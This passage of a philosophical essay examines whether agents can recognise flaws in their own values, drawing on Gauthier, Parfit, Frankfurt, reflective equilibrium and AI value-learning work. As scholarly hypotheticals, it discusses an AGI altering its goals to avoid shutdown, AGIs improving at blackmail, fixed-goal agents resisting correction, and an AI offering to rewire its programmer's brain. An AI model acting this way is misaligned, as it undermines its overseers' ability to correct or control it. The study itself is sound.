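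MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts in Gauthier's book of what changes when a person becomes a constrained maximiser. She might acquire a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes her cooperate whatever she would prefer at the time. Or she might acquire a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Gauthier wants her cooperation to be rational and voluntary, and also to constrain her pursuit of her own interest. MacIntosh argues that he can't have both, because she isn't acting voluntarily if a mechanism makes her cooperate when she would rather defect, and nothing is constraining her if she now prefers to cooperate. MacIntosh thinks the account based on new preferences is the right one.

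Only the version with new preferences is a change of values, and it needn't involve caring about anyone else. In our game, the agent could keep λ at 0 and give itself a bonus of at least 2 for cooperating with a cooperator, which would raise its payoff from 3 to at least the 5 it would get by defecting. That agent would keep its agreements without valuing its partner's welfare. The prospect of gain therefore gives a selfish agent a reason to become trustworthy, which is weaker than a reason to become less selfish.

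New preferences also last better than a mechanism. Suppose the partner moves first and has already cooperated. MacIntosh points out that if the agent could now drop its disposition to cooperate, it would be rational to do so and defect. But an agent that has changed its λ to 0.8 scores mutual cooperation at 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 and defection at 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 5, so it prefers to cooperate and, by the argument for goal preservation, has reason to keep its new values.

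### Machines that show each other their values

Unlike most people, a program might be able to rewrite its preferences at will and prove to a stranger what they are. Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would protect their goals, but he allowed that a system might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and then reveal it to deter an attacker.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception into a general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect an AGI to change its utility function mainly when it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. If nobody could observe its utility function, the AGI could keep its old values and act as if it had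 changed them.

They illustrate this with a story about a machine that only wants paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would break the promise once it had nothing to fear. So it rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. It later makes its code easier to read, so they can check that the change is real.

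Miller and colleagues see this as a challenge to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A more intelligent machine would better understand which changes to its goals would benefit it, so its goals would come to depend partly on its intelligence. But the challenge applies only to a strong version of the thesis, which says that any such combination is possible in any environment. Miller and colleagues accept that a machine with no serious rivals could keep whatever goals it started with.

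A change in values that benefits an agent needn't be a moral improvement. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. An agent that visibly made itself hate accepting less than $80 would probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. Miller and colleagues also expect AGIs to modify themselves to become better at blackmail and at resisting it. An agent that regarded every change that benefited it as moral progress would have to include becoming better at blackmail.

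A series of changes, each beneficial by an agent's values at the time, can still end badly by its original values. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then unexpectedly meet a more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new values, the extra thumbtacks from working together would more than make up for a universe without paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has consented to each change and now wants to get rid of paperclips. To prevent this, it should have included a condition in the first agreement that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original values.

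### Whether gain shows that the old values were mistaken

Gauthier argued that being trustworthy is in a person's interest. He also argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself is bad for you. If he were right, a selfish agent that found it beneficial to become cooperative would also have learned something about how it is rational to act.

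Parfit replies with a case adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill them all anyway, because they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. When the robber tortures him, the man says it is agony and asks him to carry on. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best option is to leave. Taking the drug was rational, but this doesn't make it rational to want more torture.

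In another of Parfit's cases, two people who can't deceive each other live on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which has let him enslave the other. She frees herself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then, in a lapse of memory, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She ignores him, and they die. Parfit thinks it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, because this would almost certainly end her slavery, but irrational to ignore this particular threat.

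Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later limited his claim to dispositions that the agent still has reason to believe were beneficial to acquire. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers that becoming a threat-ignorer might have been beneficial on the whole because it saved the woman's life some time ago, but that this would still be no reason to die over a coconut today. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be beneficial at the time of the act. But then he would lose his defence of keeping promises, since being trustworthy often benefits people when they make an agreement but no longer does when they have to carry it out.

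Parfit also presents an objection, which he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that applies to λ as well. Suppose a selfish agent adopts λ = 0.8 because this will be best for itself. If pure selfishness is the right standard, then 0.8 is the wrong weight, though a useful one to have. If pure selfishness is the wrong standard, then doing well by that standard is no evidence that 0.8 is right. Either way, the benefit of switching is not a reason to think 0.8 is a better weight than 0, though there might be other reasons to think so.

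I think Parfit wins this argument, at least on the question of mistaken values.

 The selfish agent still wants what it always wanted when it decides to change, and it changes because other agents will treat it better.

### Disagreeing with one's later self

An agent whose preferences conflict with each other can have a reason to change them even if nobody else can see them. Preferences about time are an example. Hibbard's proof that an agent will keep its policy assumed a constant discount factor γ, so that each extra day of delay reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the first day of delay matters much more than later ones. A simple version is

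value = amount / (1 + delay)

Suppose an agent that discounts in this way can have either 10 units of welfare on day 10 or 15 units on day 11.

| Day on which it compares them | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 | Wait for the 15 |
| Day 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | Indifferent |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | Take the 10 |

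On day 0, the agent wants to wait for the 15, but it can predict that on day 10 it will take the 10 instead. It therefore has a reason to restrict its later choice, for example by giving up the option of the 10 in advance, or to change how it discounts. Either would be worth 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34 units to it on day 0.

If it does neither, a trader could exploit it. Suppose it starts with a right to the 10. On day 0 it would pay 0.1 units to exchange this for a right to the 15. On day 10 it would pay another 1 unit to change back, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 7.5. It would then have paid 1.1 units to end up with the right it started with. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*.

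Armstrong argues in *Closest stable alternative preferences* that such losses put pressure on an agent to turn itself into the equivalent of an expected utility maximiser. An agent that makes only one decision is under no such pressure, while one that makes trillions of related decisions is under a lot. But Armstrong also stresses that an unstable agent may have many stable designs it could turn into, and that if it becomes a maximiser, it may not maximise the utility function it began with.

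The discounting agent could repair its values in several ways. It could become consistent by adopting a constant γ. If γ is above 2/3, it will always wait for the 15, because 15γ is then more than 10. If γ is below 2/3, it will always take the 10. But by its own values on day 0, the agent would do best to fix its present weights to the calendar, permanently counting benefits on day 10 at 1/11 of their size and benefits on day 11 at 1/12. It would then still want to wait when day 10 came. If it put off this repair until day 10, it would fix the weights at 1 and 1/2, and take the 10. So even the same method of repair gives different values depending on when the agent uses it.

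Selfishness can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose an agent uses λ = 0.5 when it plans for next week and λ = 0.2 when it decides what to do now. If it can choose between options A and B next week, it plans to take B, which scores 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 to A's 10. When the time comes, it uses 0.2 and takes A. It could remove the conflict by using any single weight throughout, whether 0.5, 0.2 or 0. The conflict gives it a reason to settle on one weight, but no reason to think 0.2 is too selfish or 0.5 too generous.

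The agent on day 0 also has no grounds to call its later preference for the 10 a mistake. It wants the 15, and its later self will choose the 10 instead. On day 10, it could make the same complaint about any arrangement that forces it to wait. The self-interest theory, as Parfit describes it, would favour waiting on both days, because it gives equal weight to every part of a person's future. But the agent doesn't accept that principle even on day 0, when it prefers to wait only because both benefits are far away.

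Armstrong suggests two ways in which an idealised agent could stop losing out. It could keep a record of its decisions and go against its preferences only where following them would lead to a pointless loss. If it had paid on day 0 for the right to the 15, it would refuse to pay on day 10 to change back. Alternatively, it could choose at the outset a single plan that covers every situation it might face. Real agents can't remember every past decision or foresee every future one, so they would have to settle for something cruder. Armstrong says that how they would do this depends on some sort of "meta-preferences" and isn't directly determined by their preferences.

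## Does judging one's values require a second, higher set of values?

Suppose the agent with λ = 0.2 wants to be less selfish, and not because others would then treat it better. A common reply in online discussions is that a function you want to change was never your utility function. A utility function is supposed to cover everything an agent wants, and this one omits the agent's wish to be less selfish.

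Suppose the agent has a second ranking, M, that ranks utility functions as a utility function ranks outcomes. Its present utility function, U, has λ = 0.2, and M ranks the function with λ = 1 higher. Someone offers the agent the pill that sets λ to 1. Under U, taking the pill scores 8 and refusing it scores 10, but taking it is better according to M.

If the agent takes the pill, it acts on M. M is then its real utility function, and U was only a working rule that it followed until the two disagreed, so there is really only one level. If the agent refuses the pill, it acts on U, and M has no effect, since we could delete M and the agent would behave in exactly the same way. In both cases the agent acts on one ranking without having judged that ranking. It could judge M by a further ranking, M2, but it must then act on either M2 or M, so the same problem arises again and leads to a regress.

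The agent might use U for ordinary choices and M for choices about itself. It would choose A over B, but it would also take the pill, knowing that it would then choose B. A single utility function can still describe this agent if outcomes include what the agent is like. The agent then ranks choosing B as an impartial agent first, choosing A as a selfish agent second, and choosing B as a selfish agent last. But if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so we learn very little from the fact that an agent has one.

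The argument also depends on what "utility function" means. In decision theory it is a measure of what the agent prefers, so by definition a ranking that the agent acts against isn't its utility function. Programmers often use the term for a particular piece of code. A program could store λ = 0.2 in one file and use a separate routine to edit it, and the collapse argument doesn't rule this out. But the verdict that 0.2 was too low came from the routine, which hasn't passed any test itself.

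### Wanting to want

People seem to judge their own desires, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this was what made them persons. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls a desire about one's desires a second-order desire. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wants to crave the drug, so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

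Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in to the craving, he acts on his own desire but against the will he wants to have. Another addict might have the same conflicting desires and not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this addict a *wanton*, someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*). A wanton can still reason well about how to get what he wants.

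The unwilling addict's second-order volition can affect what he does even if he takes the drug every time. For example, it might lead him to book a place at a clinic. But an agent can have a second-order volition without criticising its first-order desires. A paperclip maximiser that guards its goal wants its desire for paperclips to keep motivating it. It formed that wish because doing so serves the goal, so the wish could hardly give it grounds for finding fault with the goal.

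Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just another desire. It adds a competitor to a conflict without giving any of the desires a special position. Someone who enjoys pop songs might wish they preferred opera, then decide on reflection that this wish is snobbery they should drop. A person can also be a wanton about their second-order desires, not caring which of them they act on.

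Adding more levels of preference doesn't help. *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces an example from the psychologist Keith Stanovich about John, a smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. Asked to choose between this second-order preference and his preference for smoking, John sides with the second-order one, which is a third-order judgement. Stanovich thinks such judgements can help bring the lower levels into agreement. He sees no limit in principle to the number of levels, though three above the first is probably as many as most people can manage. John now has two levels against smoking and one for it, but it isn't clear why the number of levels on each side should matter, and another smoker's third-order preference might favour smoking.

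Watson proposed distinguishing what a person values from what they merely want. His example is a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing good in doing so. According to Watson, people mostly ask which action is most worth doing, not which desire they want to act on. This explains why the player can dismiss the urge without appealing to a higher desire. But an agent that wants to know whether its values are flawed must still ask whether judging those values requires a higher set.

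Frankfurt saw from the start that the levels could go on without end. In 1971 he said a person stops the series by identifying decisively with one desire, but this leaves it unclear why the stopping point isn't arbitrary. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) he compared stopping the series to deciding when to stop checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice and got the same total may stop because they are confident that further checks would agree, not only because they are tired. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he described *wholeheartedness* as being satisfied with one's desires, where satisfaction is the absence of any tendency to change, not another desire or judgement.

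The absence of a wish to change does end the regress, because it doesn't need approval from a higher level. But a sum has a correct total, and someone checking it can still get it wrong by repeating a mistake. Frankfurt offers no comparable standard for desires. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004) he accepts that a wholehearted person can also be thoroughly wicked. A paperclip maximiser with no wish to alter itself would also count as wholehearted.

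### Jeffrey's smoker

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey wanted to show that such preferences are at least consistent. His article *Preference among Preferences*, in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), discusses a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains the formal device. Jeffrey uses a connective, "Pref", which joins two sentences to make a new one. Since the result is itself a sentence, it can go on either side of another "Pref":

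smoke Pref abstain

(abstain Pref smoke) Pref (smoke Pref abstain)

The second line compares two states the smoker might be in, preferring to smoke and preferring to abstain. It doesn't contradict the first line, as it would if it meant that he preferred abstaining to smoking. In Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent can assign a desirability to any sentence, including "I prefer to abstain", by averaging the utilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

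Both lines can be true, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a cigarette does 3 units of harm to a smoker's health and, if he has the craving, gives him 2 units of pleasure. Going without one while he has the craving causes him 2 units of distress.

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Has the craving | 2 − 3 = −1 | −2 |
| Doesn't have the craving | −3 | 0 |

The smoker has a craving, so he prefers smoking, with a utility of −1, to abstaining, with a utility of −2. Without the craving he would prefer to abstain and would have a utility of 0, so he would rather have that preference. The argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to him because his utility depends on the craving itself as well as on what he does, which violates modification independence.

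But Jeffrey's smoker doesn't escape the collapse. Both of his preferences come from a single utility function, and by that function the craving just makes him worse off, as a leaking roof would, so he has found fault with one of his desires but not with the function.

Suppose the selfish agent likewise minds being selfish, and loses 3 units of utility for as long as λ is 0.2. Refusing the pill and taking A is now worth 10 − 3 = 7, and taking the pill is still worth 8, so it takes the pill. If it lost only 1 unit, refusing would be worth 9 and it would stay selfish. As Watson would expect, the distaste is just one more desire competing with the others. The agent's choice depends on whether the distaste is above or below 2 units, and the utility function doesn't determine how strong that distaste should be.

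A more recent model keeps the two levels further apart. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, begins with an agent that cares only about the act of choosing and not about what follows from it. The value of choosing option x from a menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

The function v scores the options by the preferences the agent thinks it ideally should have, and r(A) is a reference option from the same menu. In one of Ji's examples, a person divides resources between himself and a stranger. He expects to be selfish but would prefer to prefer fairness. Suppose v gives a fair division 10 and a selfish one 4. If the reference is the worst option, he scores 6 for choosing fairly and 0 for choosing selfishly, which we could call pride. If the reference is the best option, he scores 0 for choosing fairly and −6 for choosing selfishly, which is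 closer to guilt. If he has only one option, he scores 0, because the outcome doesn't reflect a choice.

This captures something a ranking of the divisions would miss, since the same fair division can be worth 6 or 0 depending on what he turned down. But the model takes the ideal ranking v as given, so someone whose v put the selfish division first would be proud of keeping the money. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) describes an evaluator who values each choice for its outcome and for what it reveals about the chooser's preferences. A single ranking of choices then covers both concerns, which merges the levels again.

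Ji also describes a case in which ranking preferences clearly has a practical use. Someone who will receive a share of some money must choose who divides it, and can see how each candidate divided it before. He is choosing between the candidates' preferences, but he cares only about his own wealth, so he judges their values by his present ones. M is useful for ranking other agents' utility functions. The problem arises when an agent uses M to rank the utility function that its own ranking comes from.

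### Values that judge one another

*Reflective equilibrium* is a way to judge one's values without the higher set that the argument so far assumes is necessary. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either one, and they continue until the principles and judgements agree. They can revise any belief or value, but never all of them at once, so they always have others to judge by.

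Suppose an agent finds that it holds three commitments. It thinks it was right to take A over B, which requires a λ below 0.3. It thinks it was right on another occasion to give up 4 units so that others could gain 10, which requires a λ above 0.4. And it thinks it should weigh others' welfare the same way every time. These commitments are inconsistent. The agent can conclude from its own commitments that it was too selfish when it took A, but it could equally decide that it was too generous on the other occasion, or give up the demand for a constant weight.

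Rawls narrows the options by admitting only *considered judgements*, which people make in conditions favourable to judging well. He excludes judgements we make when we are upset or frightened, or when we have something to gain from the outcome. The agent had something at stake on both occasions, so it would have to discount both judgements and rely on how it judges conflicts between other people. This would probably lead it towards a higher λ, but because of what Rawls excludes rather than because of the demand for coherence. A thoroughly selfish agent may see no reason to distrust a judgement just because it stood to gain.

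Norman Daniels developed a wider version in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). He adds background theories, such as theories of what persons are or what morality is for in a society. These theories have to support the principles on grounds that don't just repeat the original moral judgements, because otherwise they would add no independent check. In our example, a theory of why agents give others' welfare any weight might favour one of the three repairs.

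The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that judgements that weren't credible to begin with, such as prejudices, don't become credible by being made coherent. Daniels replied that observations of the physical world are credible partly because theories explain why observers are reliable, and that it was too early to rule out something similar for ethics. He may be right, but until ethics has such a theory, the agent doesn't know how credible its starting judgements are.

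Whether reflective equilibrium is a standard or only a procedure depends on why its results are right. If they are right because the agent reached them by this process, reaching equilibrium is the standard, and two agents that start from different values may each be right to call the other's values flawed. If the process is a way of finding out something that would be true anyway, it is only a procedure, and the standard is something outside it. Daniels leaned towards the second view. He thought that if people converged on the same equilibrium, their agreement might be evidence of moral truth but wouldn't make anything true.

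Christine Korsgaard's test in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is meant to have more content. A reflective being can step back from any impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act, and Korsgaard holds that the impulse is a reason if it survives this scrutiny. The scrutiny is Kantian, since the agent must ask whether it could will the principle behind the act as a law. People endorse principles partly as members of groups such as a family or a profession. Korsgaard argues that these identities matter to us only because we need some identity to act at all, and that anyone who sees this must value their own humanity, and then everyone else's.

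If this argument works, the regress stops at a value that no reflective agent can do without. In a reply printed in the same book, G. A. Cohen describes a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When tempted to show mercy, the Mafioso can step back, ask whether the temptation gives him a reason to act, and find that his code forbids it, so he seems to pass the test. Korsgaard grants that he is under a real obligation of a sort, but thinks further reflection would require him to give up the code because it conflicts with the value of humanity. So he fails the test only if valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity in everyone, and many philosophers doubt the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Without that step, the Mafioso can endorse his values on reflection as well as anyone else can.

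### When bad values pass

Cohen's Mafioso approves of his own values, as the paperclip maximiser does. Yudkowsky stresses that mistakes in a reflectively consistent degree of freedom don't correct themselves. If a self-improving program can't beat people at poker, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, we can expect it to fix this as it becomes more capable, because these are faults by its own standards. Wanting paperclips instead of human flourishing is not a fault by the paperclip maximiser's standards. He thinks the same holds for decision theories and for *priors*, the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence.

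If good and bad values are both certain to pass a test, passing it is no evidence that an agent's values are good. An agent that gave its values a 10% chance of being good should still give them 10% afterwards. Passing would be evidence if bad values failed more often, perhaps because many of them rest on false beliefs. If good values always passed and bad ones passed half the time, the probability would rise to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. But for maximisers with fixed welfare weights, every weight from 0.2 to 1 passes, so passing doesn't help distinguish good weights from bad ones. Failing the test is more informative. An agent that disapproves of its own values, like the one that uses different weights for this week and next, knows that something has to change, though not which part.

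The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that these settings won't fix themselves. Rather than try to get every setting right in advance, he preferred to build systems that defer to human judgements, including those humans would make on reflection. Such a system could treat its first settings as temporary. But deference looks like another reflectively consistent degree of freedom. An agent that already defers has reason to continue, but one that doesn't has no reason to start, so the designers would still have to get that setting right.

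Armstrong argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that reflective equilibrium has the same weakness as a paperclip maximiser's self-approval, although it seems better protected because many different values have to agree. The process stops once the agent's morality is consistent and the agent has no further urge to change it. This stopping condition is self-referential, because the agent judges its final morality by that same morality and not by the values it started with. People hope that good starting values will lead to a good result, but the stopping condition doesn't require one.

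Errors make this worse, because they tend to end the process too early. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one of the two values at any point makes the task easier, and the lost value is unlikely to return because what remains is consistent without it. If the chance of dropping a value by mistake is 1% in each round of reflection, the chance of still having both after 100 rounds is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An agent torn between its own welfare and everyone else's could reach a stable λ of 0 in this way and would then see nothing wrong with it.

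Armstrong lists several kinds of remedy: preventing errors, specifying the right values beforehand, staying close to the starting point, and learning what bad endpoints look like so the agent can avoid them. The last three add a check beyond whether a morality meets its own standards. One reader proposed that resolving an inconsistency should never make a morality less complex, so that the agent couldn't simply drop values. Another gave the counterexample of a moral code with different rules for people of different races. Removing the racial distinction would make the code both more consistent and simpler, so the proposed rule would forbid a change that most of us want. Other readers doubted that values should converge at all, and suggested asking instead what kind of process of change we would want.

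### Agents without a single ranking

The collapse argument assumed that the agent had one utility function, which expected utility theory doesn't guarantee. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that an agent choosing between gambles maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. One of these is *completeness*, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyday preferences are often incomplete. For example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't have to decide how she ranks the other four.

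Suppose an agent cares about its own welfare and others', but has no settled exchange rate between them. It prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher for every weight λ on others' welfare from 0.2 to 0.5. Option A scores 10 at every λ, while B scores 8 at one end of the range and 14 at the other, so the agent prefers neither. If it were indifferent between them, adding one unit of its own welfare to A would make it prefer A. But A would then score 11, which is still between 8 and 14, so the agent would still prefer neither.

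If we ask which weight is this agent's real one, there is no answer. It can reflect on the cases it cares about, settle on 0.4 and take B, and it won't have overruled any preference it had. Its reflection wasn't idle, because it settled a choice that its motives had left open. A defender of the collapse argument could say that 0.4 must have been its weight all along. But nothing about the agent beforehand need have made it settle on 0.4 instead of 0.25. An agent with a richer set of motives, such as comfort, affection for particular people and a sense of fairness, can go further and fault each of them by the others. (Sen's idea of ranking one's own possible rankings would suit such an agent, and that ranking can have gaps too.)

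Gaps of this kind can leave an agent open to a money pump. An agent with no preference between A and B might exchange A for B, then exchange B for a version of A that gives it 9 units, since 9 is also between 8 and 14. It would then have something worse than A at every weight in its range. This could be a reason to adopt a single utility function, after which the collapse argument would apply. But the agent could instead keep a record of its decisions, as Armstrong suggested, and refuse the second exchange. If its preferences ran in a circle, it would sometimes have to refuse an exchange that it preferred. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses Andreou's defence of this kind of policy. Andreou holds that disorderly preferences can be rational, and that we should give up the idea that rational agents always act on their preferences.

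So the collapse argument holds for an agent with one complete ranking, but not for an agent whose motives are still unranked, which probably includes most people. The second agent can still choose only among the verdicts its motives allow. It would give up 6 units so that others gained 10 only if its λ were above 0.6, and every weight in its range is lower than that, so it would refuse. It may wonder whether 0.2 or 0.5 fits better with the rest of what it cares about, but it could suspect that the whole range is too low only if it thought its motives could fail to match something outside them.

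## Can an agent treat its present values as an estimate of an ideal outside them?

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed building artificial agents that could believe their own final goals were wrong or incomplete. "Friendliness" is his name for the values such an agent ought to have. The agent could doubt its goals because it would hold them as hypotheses about Friendliness rather than as a definition of it. He called this *external reference semantics* because the agent's goals refer to something outside it, as its beliefs about the weather do.

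The argument for goal preservation implies that an agent will resist correction if its final goals are correct by definition. Instrumental goals don't cause this conflict. Suppose an AI is learning chemistry only because it expects this to help cure a disease. It can see in advance that it should stop if the evidence turns against chemistry, because such evidence is likely to turn up only if chemistry really won't help. Yudkowsky wanted final goals to work the same way. If an agent aims at an ideal and knows its description of that ideal may be wrong, protecting the description from every change would serve the ideal badly.

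### Three ways for an agent to describe its aim

Yudkowsky compares three ways an agent might think about its aim. For the agent with λ = 0.2, they would be as follows.

| How the agent describes its aim | Would it swap its weight for one that is easier to satisfy? | Would it let someone correct its weight? |
|---|---|---|
| "Do well by whatever weight my memory holds" | Yes | Only if it would score at least as well afterwards |
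| "Do well by a weight of 0.2" | No | No |
| "Do well by the ideal weight, which is probably 0.2" | No | Yes, if it regards the correction as evidence |

An agent that aims to satisfy whatever values are stored in its memory can replace them with ones that are easy to satisfy, without changing its aim. Yudkowsky calls this wireheading, using the word more broadly than Everitt and colleagues, whose hedonistic agent makes the same mistake. An agent whose aim is defined by a fixed weight of 0.2 avoids this, but Yudkowsky considers it too stable because it will resist its programmers' improvements as well as accidental changes.

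He explains the remaining description by analogy with the colour of the sky. A program could change the colour stored under its concept "sky" from blue to green. If it understood that the concept stands for something outside itself, it wouldn't expect the real sky to turn green. Similarly, an agent that aims at the ideal weight could change its stored λ from 0.2 to 0, but it wouldn't expect the ideal to change too.

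One might object that the agent can never compare its description with the ideal itself, because anything it thinks about the ideal is another description. Yudkowsky answers that this is true of every concept. People have only their own thoughts about the sky to reason with, and those thoughts can still be wrong. The agent only needs to distinguish the description from the thing it describes and apply different rules to each. The comparison with the sky assumes that something fixes the ideal weight as firmly as the atmosphere fixes the colour of the sky, and whether anything does is a separate question.

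### Learning from approval, disapproval and silence

The simplest way for the agent to learn about the ideal is to treat what its programmers tell it as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is 90% sure that an action X is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 ways the world might be and counts how often the programmers would approve of X, condemn it or say nothing.

| | Programmers approve | Programmers condemn | Programmers say nothing | Total |
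|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Probability that X is Friendly, after hearing this | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% | |

If the programmers approve, the AI is in one of 72,100 worlds, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so its confidence that X is Friendly rises to 99.86%. If they condemn X, it falls to 9/9,009, or about 0.1%. A single sentence from the programmers therefore makes the AI almost certain either way, though it was only fairly confident beforehand. Silence raises its confidence to 95.24%, because the programmers ignore 20% of Friendly actions but only 9% of unFriendly ones. Yudkowsky describes this effect of silence as unintended.

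### The value of finding out

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, gave the idea a general form. According to *Value learning*, he argued against giving an agent a simple reward to maximise, because the reward can come apart from what its designers value. He proposed value uncertainty, in which the agent spreads its probability over a pool of candidate utility functions. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that his agent scores each possible future by the probabilities it would assign to the candidates if that future came about. In symbols:

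score(action) = Σ P(future, given the action) × [ Σ P(U is correct, given that future) × U(future) ]

The outer sum runs over possible futures and the inner one over candidate utility functions.

Suppose our agent thinks the ideal weight is 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0.2. Option A scores 10 either way. Option B scores 8 if the ideal is 0.2 and 24 if it is 1, so its expected score is 8(1 − p) + 24p = 8 + 16p. The agent therefore takes B if p is above 1/8. If p is 0.1, B's expected score is only 9.6, so the agent takes A.

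Now suppose the agent can find out the ideal weight before it chooses. Nine times in ten it will learn that the ideal is 0.2 and take A for 10. Otherwise it will learn that the ideal is 1 and take B for 24. Its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 24 = 11.4, which is 1.4 more than it expects if it chooses without finding out, so it welcomes the correction.

The agent will accept a change to its weight that depends on what the ideal turns out to be. But it would refuse a pill that set λ to 1 regardless of the ideal, because the pill would make it choose B, which it values at 9.6. It also refused the pill when it was certain of its values.

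If an uncertain agent cannot learn anything, its uncertainty makes no difference to how it acts. With p = 0.1, its average weight is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and it ranks every option just as an agent certain of 0.28 would. The two differ only when they can learn. Suppose someone offered to look up the ideal weight and install it. The agent certain of 0.28 would foresee a 10% chance of becoming an agent that takes B, and it scores B at 9.6. Its expected score would fall from 10 to 9.96, so it would decline. The uncertain agent would expect to gain 1.4 from the same offer.

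Finding out is worth 14p when p is below 1/8 and 2 − 2p when p is above it. The value peaks at 1.75 when p is 1/8, where the agent is undecided between A and B, and is zero when the agent is certain. Less reliable advice is worth less. With p = 0.1, an adviser who is right nine times in ten, whichever weight is ideal, would raise the expected score to 11.08. An adviser who is right 55% of the time would add nothing, because the agent would choose A whatever the adviser said.

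*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a short proof that learning the correct reward function never has negative value. An agent that can choose the best plan for each candidate reward function does at least as well on average as one that must choose a single plan for all of them. The proof assumes that learning doesn't change anything else. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list known exceptions to the parallel theorem about learning ordinary facts, including cases where other people react to what the agent finds out.

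The prisoner's dilemma from earlier gives an example involving values. Suppose p is 0.6, so the agent's average weight is 0.68, and its partner can see this weight. Since 0.68 is just above 2/3, both cooperate, and the agent expects to score 3 + 0.68 × 3 = 5.04. If the agent learned the ideal first, its weight would have a 40% chance of falling to 0.2, in which case both would defect. Its expected score would then be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 4.08, so it would rather not learn the ideal.

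London and Mohseni's theorem is about an agent that thinks more carefully about what it already values. They describe an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility. One condition is that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations it expects to reach after further thought. The refinements they consider make an agent's commitments more precise, but don't show that the commitments were wrong.

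These calculations also assume that the two utility functions share a scale. The usual formula counts a unit of the agent's own welfare as 1 on both. Counting a unit of others' welfare as 1 on both would be just as natural, and would mean multiplying the function with λ = 0.2 by 5. That function then gives A 50 and B 40, while the function with λ = 1 still gives them 10 and 24, so the agent takes B only if p is above 5/12, not 1/8. With p at 0.25, it would take B on the first scale and A on the second. Learning would still be worthwhile on either scale, but learning more about the ideal weight wouldn't tell the agent which scale to use while it remained uncertain, so the designer has to choose one.

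### When a signal takes the place of the ideal

Some agents would appear to aim at an ideal while actually aiming at whatever changed their probability estimates. Yudkowsky tells a story in which a programmer instructs an AI to love its mummy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, it decides that its real goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain to maximize that satisfaction.

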